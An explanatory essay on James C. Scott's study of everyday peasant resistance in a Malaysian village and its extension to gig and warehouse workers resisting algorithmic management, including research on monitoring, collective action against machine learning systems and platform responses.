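# James C. Scott's Weapons of the Weak and resistance to algorithmic power

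## What did Scott find in Sedaka, and when does everyday resistance work?

*Weapons of the Weak* (1985), by James C. Scott, is a study of how poor people resist the powerful without openly defying them. Scott (1936–2024), an American political scientist who taught at Yale University, based it on fieldwork in a Malaysian rice village. He used the term "everyday resistance" for the quiet, usually disguised acts he saw there, by which subordinate people reduce what the powerful take from them or advance their own claims. The "weapons of the weak" are the means of such resistance, including foot-dragging, pilfering, feigned ignorance, desertion, sabotage and false compliance, which means appearing to obey a rule while defeating its purpose. Scholars have since applied the idea in very different settings, most recently to workers managed by software. Some writers on AI, many of whom don't cite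 Scott, argue that the technology could eliminate such resistance.

When Scott began, students of peasant politics mostly studied revolts. The Vietnam War had drawn their attention to them, and archives hold the most material on peasants from times when they frightened the state. "Resistance" then meant organized opposition to an institution, according to *Resistance and Ethnographic Refusal*, a later anthropology essay. Scott thought this focus on revolts was misplaced. Peasant revolts are rare, governments crush nearly all of them, and the few that succeed tend to install a state that takes more from the countryside than the old one did. If the poor defend their interests in ordinary times, they must do it by other means.

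The village, which Scott called Sedaka to protect its residents, had about seventy households and lay in the main rice-growing area of the state of Kedah. Scott did his research between 1978 and 1980, living in the village for fourteen months. Irrigation had let farmers grow two crops a year since 1972. The larger farmers prospered, while the poor stayed as poor as before or became poorer. In 1976 combine harvesters arrived and eliminated about two-thirds of the wage work open to smallholders and landless laborers. Landlords had let tenants pay rent after the harvest and negotiate it in a bad year, but now they began charging fixed rents due before planting. Some took their land back and farmed it with machines.

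Nobody in Sedaka rebelled, partly because the changes came piecemeal and hurt only a handful of families at a time. Many of the poor also had a rich relative or employer they could not risk offending, and the young could leave for work in the cities. The poor were also afraid. When about ten thousand people demonstrated over rice prices in the state capital in January 1980, police arrested more than ninety on the spot and then went from village to village.

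### What counts as resistance

Scott defines resistance by intention. An act counts if a member of a subordinate class means it to reduce or refuse a superior class's claims (to rent, taxes, labor, deference) or to advance claims against that class (to work, land, charity, respect). The act need not succeed, and one person can do it alone. But in *Everyday Forms Of Resistance*, a 1989 article that restates the argument, Scott excludes gains made at the expense of other poor people, such as those of a sharecropper who wins a tenancy by outbidding his neighbor.

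Scott's clearest explanation of everyday resistance compares quiet acts with open ones that have the same goal. Squatters may move onto an estate a few at a time instead of invading it openly, and soldiers may desert instead of mutinying. People who resist quietly give up any public claim to be in the right, but they are safer and sometimes gain more.

Intention is hard to establish when people have every reason to keep silent about it, and rice theft in Sedaka is the clearest example. During the main season of 1979–80, Scott tallied reported losses, most of them whole sacks of threshed grain that farmers had left in the field overnight. They came to perhaps twenty to twenty-five sacks, less than 1 percent of the village's harvest. Most of the victims were among the richest third of households, and everyone assumed that local poor men were responsible. Twice Scott heard poor men refer with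 a smile to stolen rice as a charitable gift "that one takes on his own."

Scott argues that the man who carries off the sack can be both a resister and a thief. A peasant who hides grain from the tax collector feeds himself and deprives the state of grain in one act, so it makes no sense to ask which motive is the real one. Rare and isolated acts of this kind mean little, but Scott counts such acts as resistance when they form a pattern and reflect a shared sense of justice. The rule is workable, but under it the evidence of intention comes from the group rather than the individual, and Scott conceded that he had no proof of the motives of Sedaka's actual thieves.

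Scott did hear what poor villagers said in private. Hamzah, a poor laborer who lived next door to him, said nothing when a rich farmer underpaid him for filling sacks, because he might need work from the same man again. At home he told Scott that he was "angry in my heart." Scott calls the outward deference the public transcript. The hidden transcript is what subordinate people say and do out of sight of the powerful. The greater the disparity in power, the more they hide. An observer who sees the poor only when they are with the rich will therefore mistake prudence for contentment. The rich will make the same mistake. In Sedaka, they knew less about what the poor thought of them than the poor knew about the rich.

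Other scholars have disputed almost every part of this. Among historians of slavery, Eugene Genovese had already classed stealing, lying and shirking as prepolitical at best, and Gerald Mullin had described field slaves' pilfering as a limited and perhaps self-indulgent kind of rebelliousness. On that view, Scott's villagers were merely coping. Scott replied that classes struggle over grain, labor and taxes, so keeping back some grain is part of that struggle. Selfish, unorganized acts can also have large results. In the summer of 1917, Russian peasant soldiers left the front to save their lives and to get home in time for the land seizures. Few of them intended a revolution, but their desertions dissolved the army that had put down the revolution of 1905.

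The charge of accommodation is harder to answer. A poacher who works at night concedes through his secrecy that the landowner's law is in force. Scott grants this some merit and concedes more than he needs to, writing that everyday resistance leaves the powerful in command of the public stage. But he denies that secrecy shows consent. Scholars who count only open defiance as resistance may only be measuring how much repression people face.

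That defense assumes that people's minds stay free while their bodies obey, an assumption Timothy Mitchell (1990) criticized in *Everyday metaphors of power*. Mitchell objected to dividing power into persuasion and coercion, a division on which Scott's case against "hegemony" (rule through the consent of the ruled) depends. Scott's evidence is what villagers said. When they said that protest against the combines made no difference, he took this as resignation to the inevitable, which he distinguished from seeing it as legitimate. In a passage reproduced in the Preserved Stories blog post *The link between James C. Scott's Domination and the Arts of Resistance*, Scott later writes that "hegemony" barely applies to the peasants of Sedaka and that he should have said "domination." Changing the term does not really answer Mitchell's objection.

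Another complaint is that scholars like resistance too much. Lila Abu-Lughod (1990), in *The Romance of Resistance*, proposed reading acts of resistance as a diagnostic of power that shows where and how it operates. The Bedouin women she studied hid things from men and smoked in secret, but they supported the sexual segregation that gave them the space to do so. An observer can learn a good deal from their secrets about the restrictions on women, but not whether those restrictions are weakening. Brown (1996) was harsher, criticizing anthropologists' "current love affair with resistance," in which they recast ordinary survival strategies as subtle rebellion.

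Scott warned in the book that it would be a grave mistake to romanticize the weapons of the weak, which are unlikely to do more than marginally affect exploitation. He also wrote that peasants have no monopoly on them. Landowners who face a land reform disperse their titles among several names, bribe officials and change their crops. They too are weaker than the state, though unlike peasants they can also hire lawyers and lobby. The outcomes of everyday resistance still need research, according to *Everyday forms of resistance in theory and practice*, a later assessment of Scott's legacy. If the effect is usually marginal, the cases to examine are those where it was larger.

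### A tax and an army

The Islamic tithe, or *zakat*, is a tax of one-tenth of the gross harvest, which farmers pay in grain. In Kedah it was local and voluntary until 1960, when the authorities centralized it and required farmers to register their acreage and yields. Villagers detested the new system. Businessmen, officials, and landlords who did not farm escaped the tax, and none of the grain came back to the village for poor relief. Some farmers never registered. Others understated their land or their crop, then delivered less than even the false figure required. They handed over rice that was damp, sprouting, or padded with straw and stones.

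In Scott's sample, the state received on average less than a fifth of the tithe the law prescribed. Farmers did not riot, petition or demonstrate, and Scott's 1987 article on the tithe, *Resistance without Protest and without Organization*, uses the case to argue that a vast range of peasant resistance involves no overt protest and needs little or no organization. Most of the farmers kept giving private tithe gifts to poor relatives, neighbors and harvest laborers, so they were not just being stingy.

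The government may have put up with it partly because prosecuting thousands of farmers over a few sacks each might have cost more than it brought in. The other reason was that the ruling party had to compete for Muslim voters in the countryside and judged that it could not risk alienating them. Scott gives this second reason more weight, writing that the authorities could have extracted more if they had been determined to, whether or not doing so paid.

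The farmers could have lost either of these protections without losing the other. With a cheap and reliable way to measure every harvest, the government could have overcome the expense of collection, but the farmers' votes would have mattered as much as before. If contested elections had ended instead, only the cost of collection would have held the government back.

Desertion from the Confederate army during the American Civil War shows quiet resistance on a larger scale. Poor white farmers from the hill country owned no slaves and resented laws that exempted many planters' sons from service, and their families went hungry in the subsistence crisis of 1862. Scott relies on the historian Armstead Robinson's estimate that as many as 250,000 men deserted or avoided conscription, five times the number of whites from the Confederate states who fought for the Union. Slaves meanwhile shirked and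 fled, which cut into the Confederacy's food supply and revenue. No one organized any of this, and the men at home relied on their families and neighbors to keep quiet about them.

Robinson considered the desertions decisive in Lee's defeat at Antietam. Desertion may have been less decisive in the war as a whole, because defeat also caused desertion, and Scott notes that military reverses sent many men home. Still, a government that has to hunt for a large part of its own recruits has fewer men left to fight the enemy.

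Such pressure does not always win concessions. By 1929–30 Soviet peasants had hidden, privately sold or destroyed so much grain and livestock that state procurement stalled. Stalin then collectivized agriculture by force, although a standoff in 1921, after open fighting, had ended with a more liberal policy toward the countryside. He saw through the peasants' disguise and wrote to the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that the outwardly harmless grain growers were waging a "quiet" war against Soviet power. Deportations, executions and famine killed ten million people, by what Scott calls a conservative estimate. Farm output collapsed, but the state controlled more of what remained.

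Hungary's communist government faced similar evasion and eventually gave way. Peasants underreported their land until, by 1954, an estimated 1.3 million acres of arable land were missing from the records. Local officials helped them because they had quotas to fill and wanted smaller ones. Scott follows the historian Istvan Rev in crediting the peasants with most of the liberalization that followed, though Stalin's death in 1953 surely helped too. Even there, the peasants suffered terribly. By 1953, the authorities had sent more than a fifth of the village population to prisons and internment camps.

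### The combine harvester

People in Kedah sabotaged the machines from the start. During trials in 1970 they came at night, threw batteries into irrigation ditches, smashed carburetors and put sand in the fuel tanks. Their neighbors told the police they knew nothing, and no case reached court. The owners posted night watchmen, and by 1979 closer guarding and official warnings had reduced sabotage to almost nothing.

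In Sedaka, the resistance came from women who worked in gangs called share groups. Each group transplanted rice seedlings at the start of a season and usually reaped the same fields at the end of it. Combine harvesters replaced the women at reaping, which had provided roughly half of their seasonal earnings, but farmers still needed people to transplant. Three of the five share groups tried to use this as leverage by telling farmers, through intermediaries, that they would be reluctant to plant for anyone who had hired a combine the season before.

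When the irrigated season of 1977 began, they told the dozen or so farmers concerned that they were busy and could not come yet, without refusing anyone. The two remaining groups took no part, but they would not accept the delayed work either. The farmers watched their seedlings pass their prime in the nursery beds, next to neighbors' fields that were already green, and they knew when the irrigation water would stop.

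This went on for more than two weeks. Then six farmers, who together cultivated nearly 100 relong (about seventy acres), let it be known in turn that they were arranging for outside laborers. The boycott collapsed when women in each of the three groups, afraid of losing the work for good, hastily sent word that they would begin within days. Three of the farmers canceled the outsiders. The other three brought them in anyway, and one used his political connections to get a gang from Thailand, as he continued to do afterward.

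Villagers on both sides told Scott that it could not have ended otherwise. "If you don't do it, others will," Hamzah said. Sedaka's women sometimes took work that others had refused. They traveled as far as thirty miles to transplant, and on at least one job they learned that the farmer had hired them because his own villagers were boycotting him over the combine. One village to the north, Permatang Buluh, did keep the machines out for three seasons. A tenant there hinted to Scott that machetes had played a part.

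Two years later, the weather shifted the advantage to the workers. Heavy rain flattened much of the 1979 irrigated crop just before the harvest, and farmers had to harvest a good part of it by hand or lose it. Threshers walked out on two farmers. As usual, they didn't announce a strike but sent word that they were sick or had pressing work elsewhere. One farmer considered hiring men from his in-laws' village, but they could not come for three days, and by then most of his cut rice would have spoiled. The walkouts helped raise the threshing rate from M$2 a sack to at least M$3.

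The excuses were as unconvincing as the transplanters' had been, and solidarity within the village was about as strong. The difference was how soon a farmer could find other workers.

Combines "also eliminate theft," Scott observes, though nobody had bought them for that purpose. Thieves took sacks left in the fields overnight, but with a combine a farmer can gather and store or sell the whole crop in a single day.

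### Four conditions

Scott does not list the conditions under which everyday resistance succeeds, but his cases suggest four: concealment, the complicity of peers, enforcement that isn't worth the resources it takes, and the dependence of the powerful on other people's labor, votes, taxes or military service. This list is an inference from a few examples he chose to illustrate an argument, not a tested theory.

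Resisters did not have to hide everything. The rice thief hid his identity. The tithe evader, whose name the authorities could easily find out, hid the size of his harvest. The transplanters could hide only their purpose, since their names were known and the unplanted field was visible. This still helped them, because they had never openly refused to work and could later plant for the same farmers without publicly backing down.

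The poor of Sedaka had to work to maintain their complicity. When a villager named Samat offered a landlord M$20 more in rent and got a piece of land that Rokiah, the leader of one of the boycotting share groups, had been farming, her family stopped speaking to his. Some said she was also behind a boycott of his shop, which later failed. Sanctions like these kept the poor from undercutting one another, but they worked only within the village, while the labor market extended beyond it.

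Even petty resistance can take a lot of work to prevent. Threshers were paid by the sack, so they earned more by beating each sheaf only two or three times, which left grain on the stalks for their wives and children to glean. Farmers could prevent this only by walking the field all day. Scott wondered why even fairly poor farmers hired threshers when they could have saved as much as M$20 by doing the work themselves. One farmer told him that he would lose half his rice if he did not watch the men. Scott thought this was an exaggeration, but the farmer had judged that he gained more by supervising than by threshing. The difficulty of enforcement protects people only if their rulers care about the effort and losses involved. Stalin accepted ruined harvests to keep control.

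Whether the powerful depend on the people resisting them seems to matter most, because dependence limits what they can do even after they understand what is going on. The large farmers of Sedaka saw through the boycott within days, but they could do little except wait until they found other transplanters. Once they had, the women's excuses and solidarity no longer had any effect. By 1979 or 1980 farmers were also beginning to sow seed directly onto the fields, which requires no transplanters. Scott concluded that the new profits in Kedah came less from exploiting the poor than from ignoring and replacing them, and that this helps to explain why there was so little violence. A landlord who dismisses his tenants no longer has to face them every season, as he would if he kept them on and exploited them.

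## How do workers and users resist management by algorithm?

A Sedaka farmer who wanted his threshers to beat every sheaf properly had to walk the field all day. Employers who practice algorithmic management use software to assign, monitor, rate, pay and discipline workers, so watching them takes much less effort. In *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) reviewed the research on such systems and identified six mechanisms of control.

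Employers direct work by restricting and recommending. Uber restricted what drivers could see by hiding a passenger's destination until they had accepted the ride. Recommendations steer workers toward particular choices, such as which customer to call next. Employers evaluate work by recording and rating it. A warehouse scanner logs how long someone spends searching a bin, and software combines such data, or customers' star ratings, into a score. Employers discipline workers by replacing and rewarding them. A platform may automatically remove people whose scores fall too low, and may give those who comply more jobs, higher pay or better hours.

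Kellogg and colleagues call workers' efforts to resist or manipulate algorithmic management systems "algoactivism." The term covers lawsuits and public campaigns as well as private tricks, so it is broader than everyday resistance.

### From offer to payment

When a customer orders a meal, the platform's software picks a courier, partly by location, and sends an offer to their phone. Some couriers try to influence that choice. In *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, Cameron and Rahman mention Amazon delivery drivers who hung their phones in trees near distribution centers so that the software would register them as closer to the next order.

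The offer a courier sees may leave out part of the tip. *Disrupting Platform Capitalism*, a 2026 conference paper whose author spent three years as a gig worker and activist in the United States, describes couriers who run several apps at once and use outside apps to find out the hidden tip. Neither practice closely matches anything on Scott's list. Switching to a rival for an hour is a small desertion, but contractors are free to do it, and finding out what a job pays before taking it is ordinary prudence. In Sedaka the poor did most of the hiding, whereas *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026) points out that delivery platforms hold vast amounts of data on couriers and give them only minimal instructions.

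A courier who accepts an order gets a route, an estimated arrival time and a target for completing the delivery. *Everyday Algorithmic Resistance* (Huang, 2025) extends Scott's theory to migrant food-delivery drivers at this stage. The drivers ignored the planned route, paced their workload, used bots to manipulate the system and sometimes relayed orders among themselves. Pacing is foot-dragging in Scott's sense, but ignoring the route may not be, since a shortcut also gives the platform a faster delivery.

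A delivery platform's records continue to affect a courier's income after the customer has paid. *Algorithms of Resistance* (Bonini and Treré, 2024) describes Stefano, a photographer in the Italian port of Livorno who began delivering for Deliveroo during the first COVID-19 lockdown. One Saturday night he forgot to cancel a shift. Afterward the app assigned him only shifts with few deliveries. Other couriers in a WhatsApp group explained that his reliability score had dropped from 100 percent to 98, and one of them taught him how to cancel an assignment without losing points. Stefano said he would have quit without the group.

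The WhatsApp group is the nearest thing in delivery work to a hidden transcript, and it also provides the complicity of peers that Sedaka's poor relied on. Its members could be wrong, because they were inferring how the software worked from their own experience. Bonini and Treré are careful to describe these inferences as what the couriers imagined.

Bonini and Treré call such tricks "algorithmic agency," the ability to shape what an algorithm does for one's own benefit. They warn against confusing this with power, because the platform still sets the terms of service and designs the app. In a later conference paper, *From micro-resistance to movement*, they cite Scott and argue that small acts of defiance prepare the ground for organized movements. They interviewed 68 couriers in Italy, Spain, India, China and Mexico in 2020 and 2021. Chat groups plainly help with both tricks and strikes.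 It is harder to show that the tricks lead to the strikes, and Scott did not think everyday resistance had to lead to anything larger to matter.

### Less room at each stage

Cameron and Rahman compared two large platforms, which they call RideHail and FindWork. Cameron worked as a RideHail driver and conducted 107 interviews with 63 drivers. Rahman interviewed 59 freelancers and 18 customers on FindWork, a marketplace for skilled jobs such as software development, and obtained the messages from 200 projects. On both platforms, workers had the most room to resist before a job began and the least after it ended.

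Some workers acted before the job began, when customers could not yet rate them. RideHail drivers phoned riders, pretending to check a name, and tried to learn the destination. If they didn't want the trip, they pressed the rider to cancel, because the platform penalized drivers who canceled too often. Some freelancers would not start until the client had promised five stars.

Once work started, customers were watching, and workers often needed their cooperation. One freelancer persuaded a satisfied client to close their contract and open another for the same computer game, so he would get two ratings for one project. Another had failed to finish a mobile app and feared a bad review. He refunded eight hours' pay and withheld the source code until the client gave him a perfect score.

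After the job, drivers who expected a low rating could give the rider one first, in the hope that the company would discount both. They could also file a dispute, which few expected to win. Some bought dashboard cameras to collect evidence.

The phone call on a pretext is feigned ignorance. The second contract is false compliance, since the freelancer follows the rules on ratings while making the ratings less informative. Bargaining over source code is open toward the client and hidden only from the platform, and a dispute is an undisguised formal complaint.

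Scott does not count gains made at the expense of other poor people as resistance, which is also relevant to drivers who talked riders into canceling. The platform lost a fare, but the rider paid the cancellation fee and may have been no better off than the driver.

Most of these tactics relied on the platforms not examining what workers and customers said to each other. Workers believed that the platforms didn't examine these conversations, or at least didn't act on them, but the fieldwork ended in 2019.

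### Off the app in Lagos

Drivers for Uber and its rival Bolt in Lagos, Nigeria, made some trips without the app. They would warn a passenger about traffic or bad roads and suggest canceling, then make the trip anyway for a lower fare. Some passengers proposed this arrangement themselves. The researcher Arubayi described the practice in The Conversation, drawing on interviews with 25 drivers over six months, 40 trips on the platforms and three focus groups.

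The offline trip is the tactic in these studies that most resembles tithe evasion in Kedah. Drivers hide the fare from the platform, which claims a commission on it, as the farmers hid their grain. The passenger also has to keep quiet, but the discount is a good reason to do so, so the driver does not have to rely on solidarity.

Small sums matter a great deal to drivers. WeeTracker's *Nigeria’s E-Hailing Drivers Are Taking ‘Offline Trips’ To Dodge Fees* (2026) gives one driver's figures for a 38-kilometer trip on Bolt. The app showed a fare of about 11,000 naira ($8). After Bolt's 25 percent commission and 6,600 naira for fuel, the driver had 1,900 naira ($1.39) left for more than an hour's work.

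Nigerian drivers have also resisted openly. In March 2026, drivers in Lagos and neighboring Ogun State switched off their apps in protest, according to an opinion piece in Peoples Gazette (2026). This was closer to a strike than to covert resistance. Arubayi also heard about a passenger who refused to pay. After someone posted the story in a WhatsApp group, about 27 drivers went to see her, seized her iPhone and collected the fare plus damages. Drivers also use such groups to swap quiet tricks, but here they openly intimidated someone, and their target was a customer rather than the company.

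### Winning the game in an Amazon warehouse

Warehouse workers cannot take their work off the system like this. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) report on a two-year ethnography of Amazon warehouse workers. Cheon had no access to the buildings, so she followed three online communities of workers and interviewed 16 of their members.

Amazon measures a "picker," who retrieves items from the shelves, by the number of items scanned per hour. Workers online said the standard was just over 200 for new hires and 420 in peak season. If several minutes pass without a scan, the system records "time off task," which the worker has to explain to a manager. One interviewee said workers were fired instantly for more than two hours of it. Managers can correct the record when the equipment has failed, so workers benefit from being on good terms with them.

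Cheon and Erickson sort the workers' tricks into three forms of resistance. Most were "active consenting-resistance," in which workers accept the target and exploit flaws in the tracking to meet it. They choose quick items over slow ones, or scan in an order that makes them look faster. A worker may also scan an item at a friend's station to hide the friend's absence. "Passive consenting-resistance" means breaking a rule without being noticed, for example by sitting on a sturdy box at a workstation that has no chair. In "non-consenting resistance," workers try to avoid working under the system at all, by hiding in the restroom or faking their location when they clock in.

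Most of this resistance fits Scott's categories. Manipulating the scan rate is false compliance, resting on a box is foot-dragging, and clocking in from somewhere else is a kind of desertion in which the worker still receives full pay.

But false compliance has to defeat the purpose of the rule, and the scanning tricks may not. The sociologist Michael Burawoy made a related objection in 1979, after working in a factory where the men treated their production quotas as a game they called "making out." Burawoy became absorbed in it himself and noticed that he was cooperating with management to produce more, although nobody was forcing him. He argued that players cannot question the rules of a game while playing it, so "work games" secure workers' consent to the job and obscure their exploitation.

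Cheon and Erickson accept much of this. They think most of the tricks serve management's interest in high productivity, so Amazon is unlikely to stop them. But they argue that an act can be both consent and resistance, as when a worker tricks the scanner to make the rate.

That is plausible, but some tricks are more clearly resistance than others. A worker who gains a few minutes of rest, or walks less for the same rate, has reduced what the employer takes. A trick that merely produces a better number may give the worker some security, but the employer still gets as much work as before.

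Cheon and Erickson found little collective action. Workers learned tricks more online than from coworkers, because the pace and layout of the work left little chance to talk. The study can't show how many warehouse workers use such tricks, because Cheon recruited interviewees from communities where people share them.

### False compliance in the office

Office workers have deceived such systems too. Kellogg and colleagues describe a telecommunications company whose software recommended customers for salespeople to target, without showing the reasons. The salespeople earned commissions and often thought other customers were better prospects, so they only pretended to follow the recommendations. This is false compliance in the full sense, since the company did not get the change in behavior it wanted. The company eventually fired many of the salespeople, having decided, like Sedaka's large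 farmers, that it could manage without them.

Workers can respond to targets for AI use in the same way. If a company counts how often workers use an AI tool, or how much text they process with it, workers can meet the target by making requests that nobody needs. Managers then see adoption rise while the work goes on as before. Whether this is resistance depends on the motive, as it did with the rice thieves. Some workers may object to the policy, and others may just want a good performance review.

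### Acting together

None of these tricks changes what a platform offers to pay. Drivers for DoorDash, an American delivery company, tried to raise pay through a campaign called #DeclineNow, urging one another to refuse any order below a minimum payment. When a driver declines, the platform offers the order to someone else for slightly more, so the payment rises if enough drivers refuse. Although the campaign was public, a refusal made as part of it looked the same as any other refusal.

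Sigg and colleagues built a mathematical model of this strategy in *Decline Now* (2024). In the model, the strategy raises drivers' average earnings, but a driver gains by joining only if there are few surplus drivers. With a larger surplus, drivers who hold out lose orders to others who accept them. Sedaka's transplanters had the same problem when the farmers found outside laborers.

Workers can also try to change what the software learns. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, analyzed how large a group must be to do this. Suppose a freelance site trains software to label résumés by skill. The members of a group all add the same unusual but harmless marker to their résumés and pair it with the skill label they want. The software learns to associate the two. Hardt and colleagues measure success as the share of résumés that receive the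 desired label once they carry the marker. If the software learns perfectly from its data, then

success ≥ 1 − ((1 − *a*) / *a*) × *d* × *u*

where *a* is the group's share of all résumés and *u* is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the marker. The remaining term, *d*, measures how strongly those ordinary résumés favor a different label, and is at most 1.

In the worst case, where *d* = 1, if a marker appears in one ordinary résumé in a thousand and 1 percent of users take part, success is at least 1 − 99 × 0.001, or about 90 percent. On a site with 100,000 résumés, 1 percent is 1,000 people. If the marker appears in one ordinary résumé in a hundred, the group needs about 9 percent of users for the same guarantee. The group can be small because it competes only with the ordinary résumés that share its marker.

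The experiments in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* used tens of thousands of résumés from a freelance platform and more than two thousand training runs of a language model, and the results closely matched the theory. But the researchers themselves altered the résumés, so they did not have to recruit or coordinate anyone. A better label also does not guarantee more income for a freelancer, who still has to find a client.

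More recent work makes the model less favorable to workers, or at least more realistic. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers companies that train their software with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. This protects individuals but makes collective action harder. *Sync or Sink* (2025) allows for members who carry out the plan imperfectly. Mistakes in the labels do particular damage, so organizers may have to choose between recruiting more people and coordinating a small group better. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) study several groups that try to influence the same software, sometimes with different goals. They show how each group can calculate its chances of success while knowing only part of what the others are doing.

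Users can resist in similar ways. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a study of music listeners who coordinate changes to their playlists so that a streaming service will recommend a lesser-known artist more often. The strategy barely affected the quality of other people's recommendations. It remains a proposal, since nobody in the study built the app that would organize the listeners.

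Coded language is much more common and needs no organizer. TikTok users write "unalive" when they mean "kill" because they expect moderation software to suppress the ordinary word. Chinese internet users have long referred to censorship as "river crab," which in Chinese sounds like the official term "harmony." These phrases resemble a hidden transcript, except that people post them in public and most human readers understand them, since they only need to fool the software. Some users are defying a censor, while others just want more people to see their videos.

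## Does automated monitoring put an end to such resistance?

Most tactics that couriers and drivers use exploit a gap in the software, which the platform can close once it knows about it. The workers may then give up, shift to something the platform doesn't measure, or confront the company openly. Monitoring would have ended their resistance only if they gave up.

Research on algoactivism relies mostly on workers' accounts. For *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) instead conducted 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers from ten food and grocery delivery platforms. They divide a platform's response into noticing a tactic, framing it (deciding what it is and how much it matters) and acting on it.

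Managers have a harder time noticing tricks than a courier might expect. They see only traces among an enormous number of transactions, such as a courier who completes an implausible number of orders, a payment nobody can explain, or complaints about the same person from several customers. They often found tactics "by chance," as one put it, and another said a problem was hard to see within a week or two. They noticed some tactics only after couriers across a whole market had adopted them and the platform's overall figures changed. Couriers' chat groups help their members, but a trick that everyone has learned there is easier to detect.

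At the framing stage, managers first ask whether their own system is at fault and then guess at other explanations. If they suspect a courier has faked his location, they may check which mobile network or Wi-Fi his phone was using, or ask the restaurant whether he turned up. They sort what they find into gaming, fraud and industrial action. They expect some gaming in any system, and one manager said a healthy business would have less than 1 percent fraud.

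How a company responds to fraud depends on its goals. The platforms tolerated fraud while they needed orders, much as Kedah's ruling party had tolerated tithe evasion partly because it needed votes. One manager recalled that in 2015 and 2016 everyone knew about the fraud and "nobody cared about it," because the business was growing. The platforms later set up specialist teams, which still clashed with country heads who had growth targets.

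Once the platforms cared, some of their measures worked well. One platform introduced a two-digit code that couriers must get at the handover, and false claims of delivery fell by 90%. It also capped the fee for an order at £45, because couriers had been rejecting orders to push the fee up. Other measures included regular face checks to stop people sharing accounts, and a rule that blocked workers for a couple of hours after a suspicious transaction.

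These measures also affected couriers who never cheated. The cap applied to everyone's fees, and faked locations led to more intrusive tracking of all couriers. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that workers who exploit a gap are in effect testing the software for free, and so help to control themselves. That describes the fee cap well but is less convincing as a general rule, because the same managers spoke of a game of cat and mouse in which couriers kept finding new tricks. The researchers interviewed no couriers and had no access to the platforms' records, so they could not tell whether opportunities for such tricks were shrinking overall.

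The interviews took place between July 2023 and April 2024. Platforms may well have better software for spotting odd patterns by now, which would make discovery by chance less common.

### A boss nobody can see

Algorithms may also weaken resistance before any detection, because workers see no boss to oppose. *You Can't Pick Up a Phone and Talk To Someone*, a study of Uber drivers in Australia, makes this case. The researchers interviewed 21 drivers between December 2016 and March 2017 and collected 2,183 posts from a drivers' forum that contained words suggesting discontent or protest.

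When a supervisor gives an order, workers know that a person made the decision and could have made a different one. The study argues that drivers, however, tended to treat the app's commands as neutral obstacles, so they looked for ways around them instead of protesting. When they complained, a support desk sent back stock replies. Drivers also turned some of their anger on each other. Forum members elaborately mocked one driver who recommended longer hours, and others then defended him.

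Woodcock (2021), in *The Limits of Algorithmic Management*, thinks that researchers have exaggerated the power of these systems. Platforms treat their workers as self-employed, and if they supervised them closely, courts might decide that the workers were employees. They therefore rely on targets, nudges and the threat of removal from the app, and employ very few managers. Woodcock accepts that this usually works, but when workers strike, the company has few people who can respond. His essay draws on his earlier research at Deliveroo and offers little new data.

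The Australian drivers seem to have had an opponent in Uber. One said that the company wanted drivers to be unable to organize, "and they're getting it." Another called it a horrible company. They blamed Uber but thought they would lose, much as Sedaka's poor said that protest against the combines was useless. The study also gives other reasons for the lack of protest. Drivers work alone, many soon quit or drive only part-time, and the law treats them as separate businesses that may not bargain together. The researchers had no comparison group of drivers under human supervisors, so they could not separate the effect of the algorithm from these other factors.

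Experiments can compare algorithmic with human surveillance, at least on a small scale. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four such experiments. In one, 157 students came up with ideas for a theme park over Zoom while either a research assistant or an AI seemed to be watching. The AI was actually a Zoom account the researchers had created. After three minutes, the watcher told the students they weren't producing enough ideas. Those who thought an AI was watching criticized the surveillance more and performed worse. In another experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call center, and those who imagined algorithmic surveillance expressed a stronger intention to resist than those who imagined human surveillance.

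Raveendhran and Fast (2021) argue nearly the opposite, that people find tracking less unpleasant when they believe no human is watching. The two results may be compatible. Raveendhran and Fast studied tracking that gives people feedback for their own use, and the extra resistance in the call-center experiment also shrank when the surveillance was meant to help workers develop. A system that can cut off a driver's income is plainly evaluating the driver. The experiments are evidence against the idea that people oppose an algorithm less than a human watcher, but they measured individual reactions, such as students' complaints about an AI, which are far from collective action such as a strike.

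The delivery managers partly support Woodcock on strikes. One of them said that no automated system could fix riders deciding to withdraw their labor, and some platforms negotiate with riders' representatives. But companies also prepare for strikes. When too few riders are working, the software removes restaurants from the app so that customers don't place orders nobody will deliver. One platform stops updating its code during a strike, in case an accidental breakdown makes the strikers look powerful. A manager there put the loss from a strike just before Valentine's Day at about 13,000, without naming the currency, and called it "peanuts." Software can therefore limit a company's losses while it waits for a small strike to end, and managers said that most strikes were small.

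### Waiters and truck drivers

Interviews can't show how much resistance automated monitoring prevents, but two studies, one of restaurants and one of trucking, measured what happened when new technology was introduced.

In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied 392 American restaurants from five chains. The chains had bought software that examined sales records for signs that waiters were stealing, for example by pocketing a customer's cash and then cancelling the sale. Each week it sent managers a list of the most blatant cases, with the waiters' names. The vendor installed it in one restaurant after another on its own team's schedule, so the order had little to do with how much theft a restaurant had. The researchers could therefore compare changes at restaurants that had just received the software with changes over the same weeks at restaurants that had not.

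Theft that the software could identify fell by 22 percent, or $24 a week per restaurant. The weekly reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, still less than half of the usual total of about $108. Revenue rose far more, by $2,975 a week, or about 7 percent. Either the software was stopping a lot of theft that it couldn't identify, or the waiters were selling more.

Pierce and colleagues favor the second explanation. American waiters live largely on tips, so a waiter who steals less can make up some of the loss by selling more drinks and giving better service. Average tips did rise slightly. Most of the improvement came from waiters who stayed and changed their behavior, although those with a record of theft were also more likely to leave. They rarely left soon after a report to management, which suggests that they chose to quit.

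This is the best evidence that monitoring can make workers give up a practice, but many waiters kept stealing even under software that reported them by name. Combine harvesters ended rice theft in Sedaka more completely. The sales records also can't show why the waiters stole, and some of the theft was at the expense of customers, so it is unclear how much of it was resistance in James C. Scott's sense.

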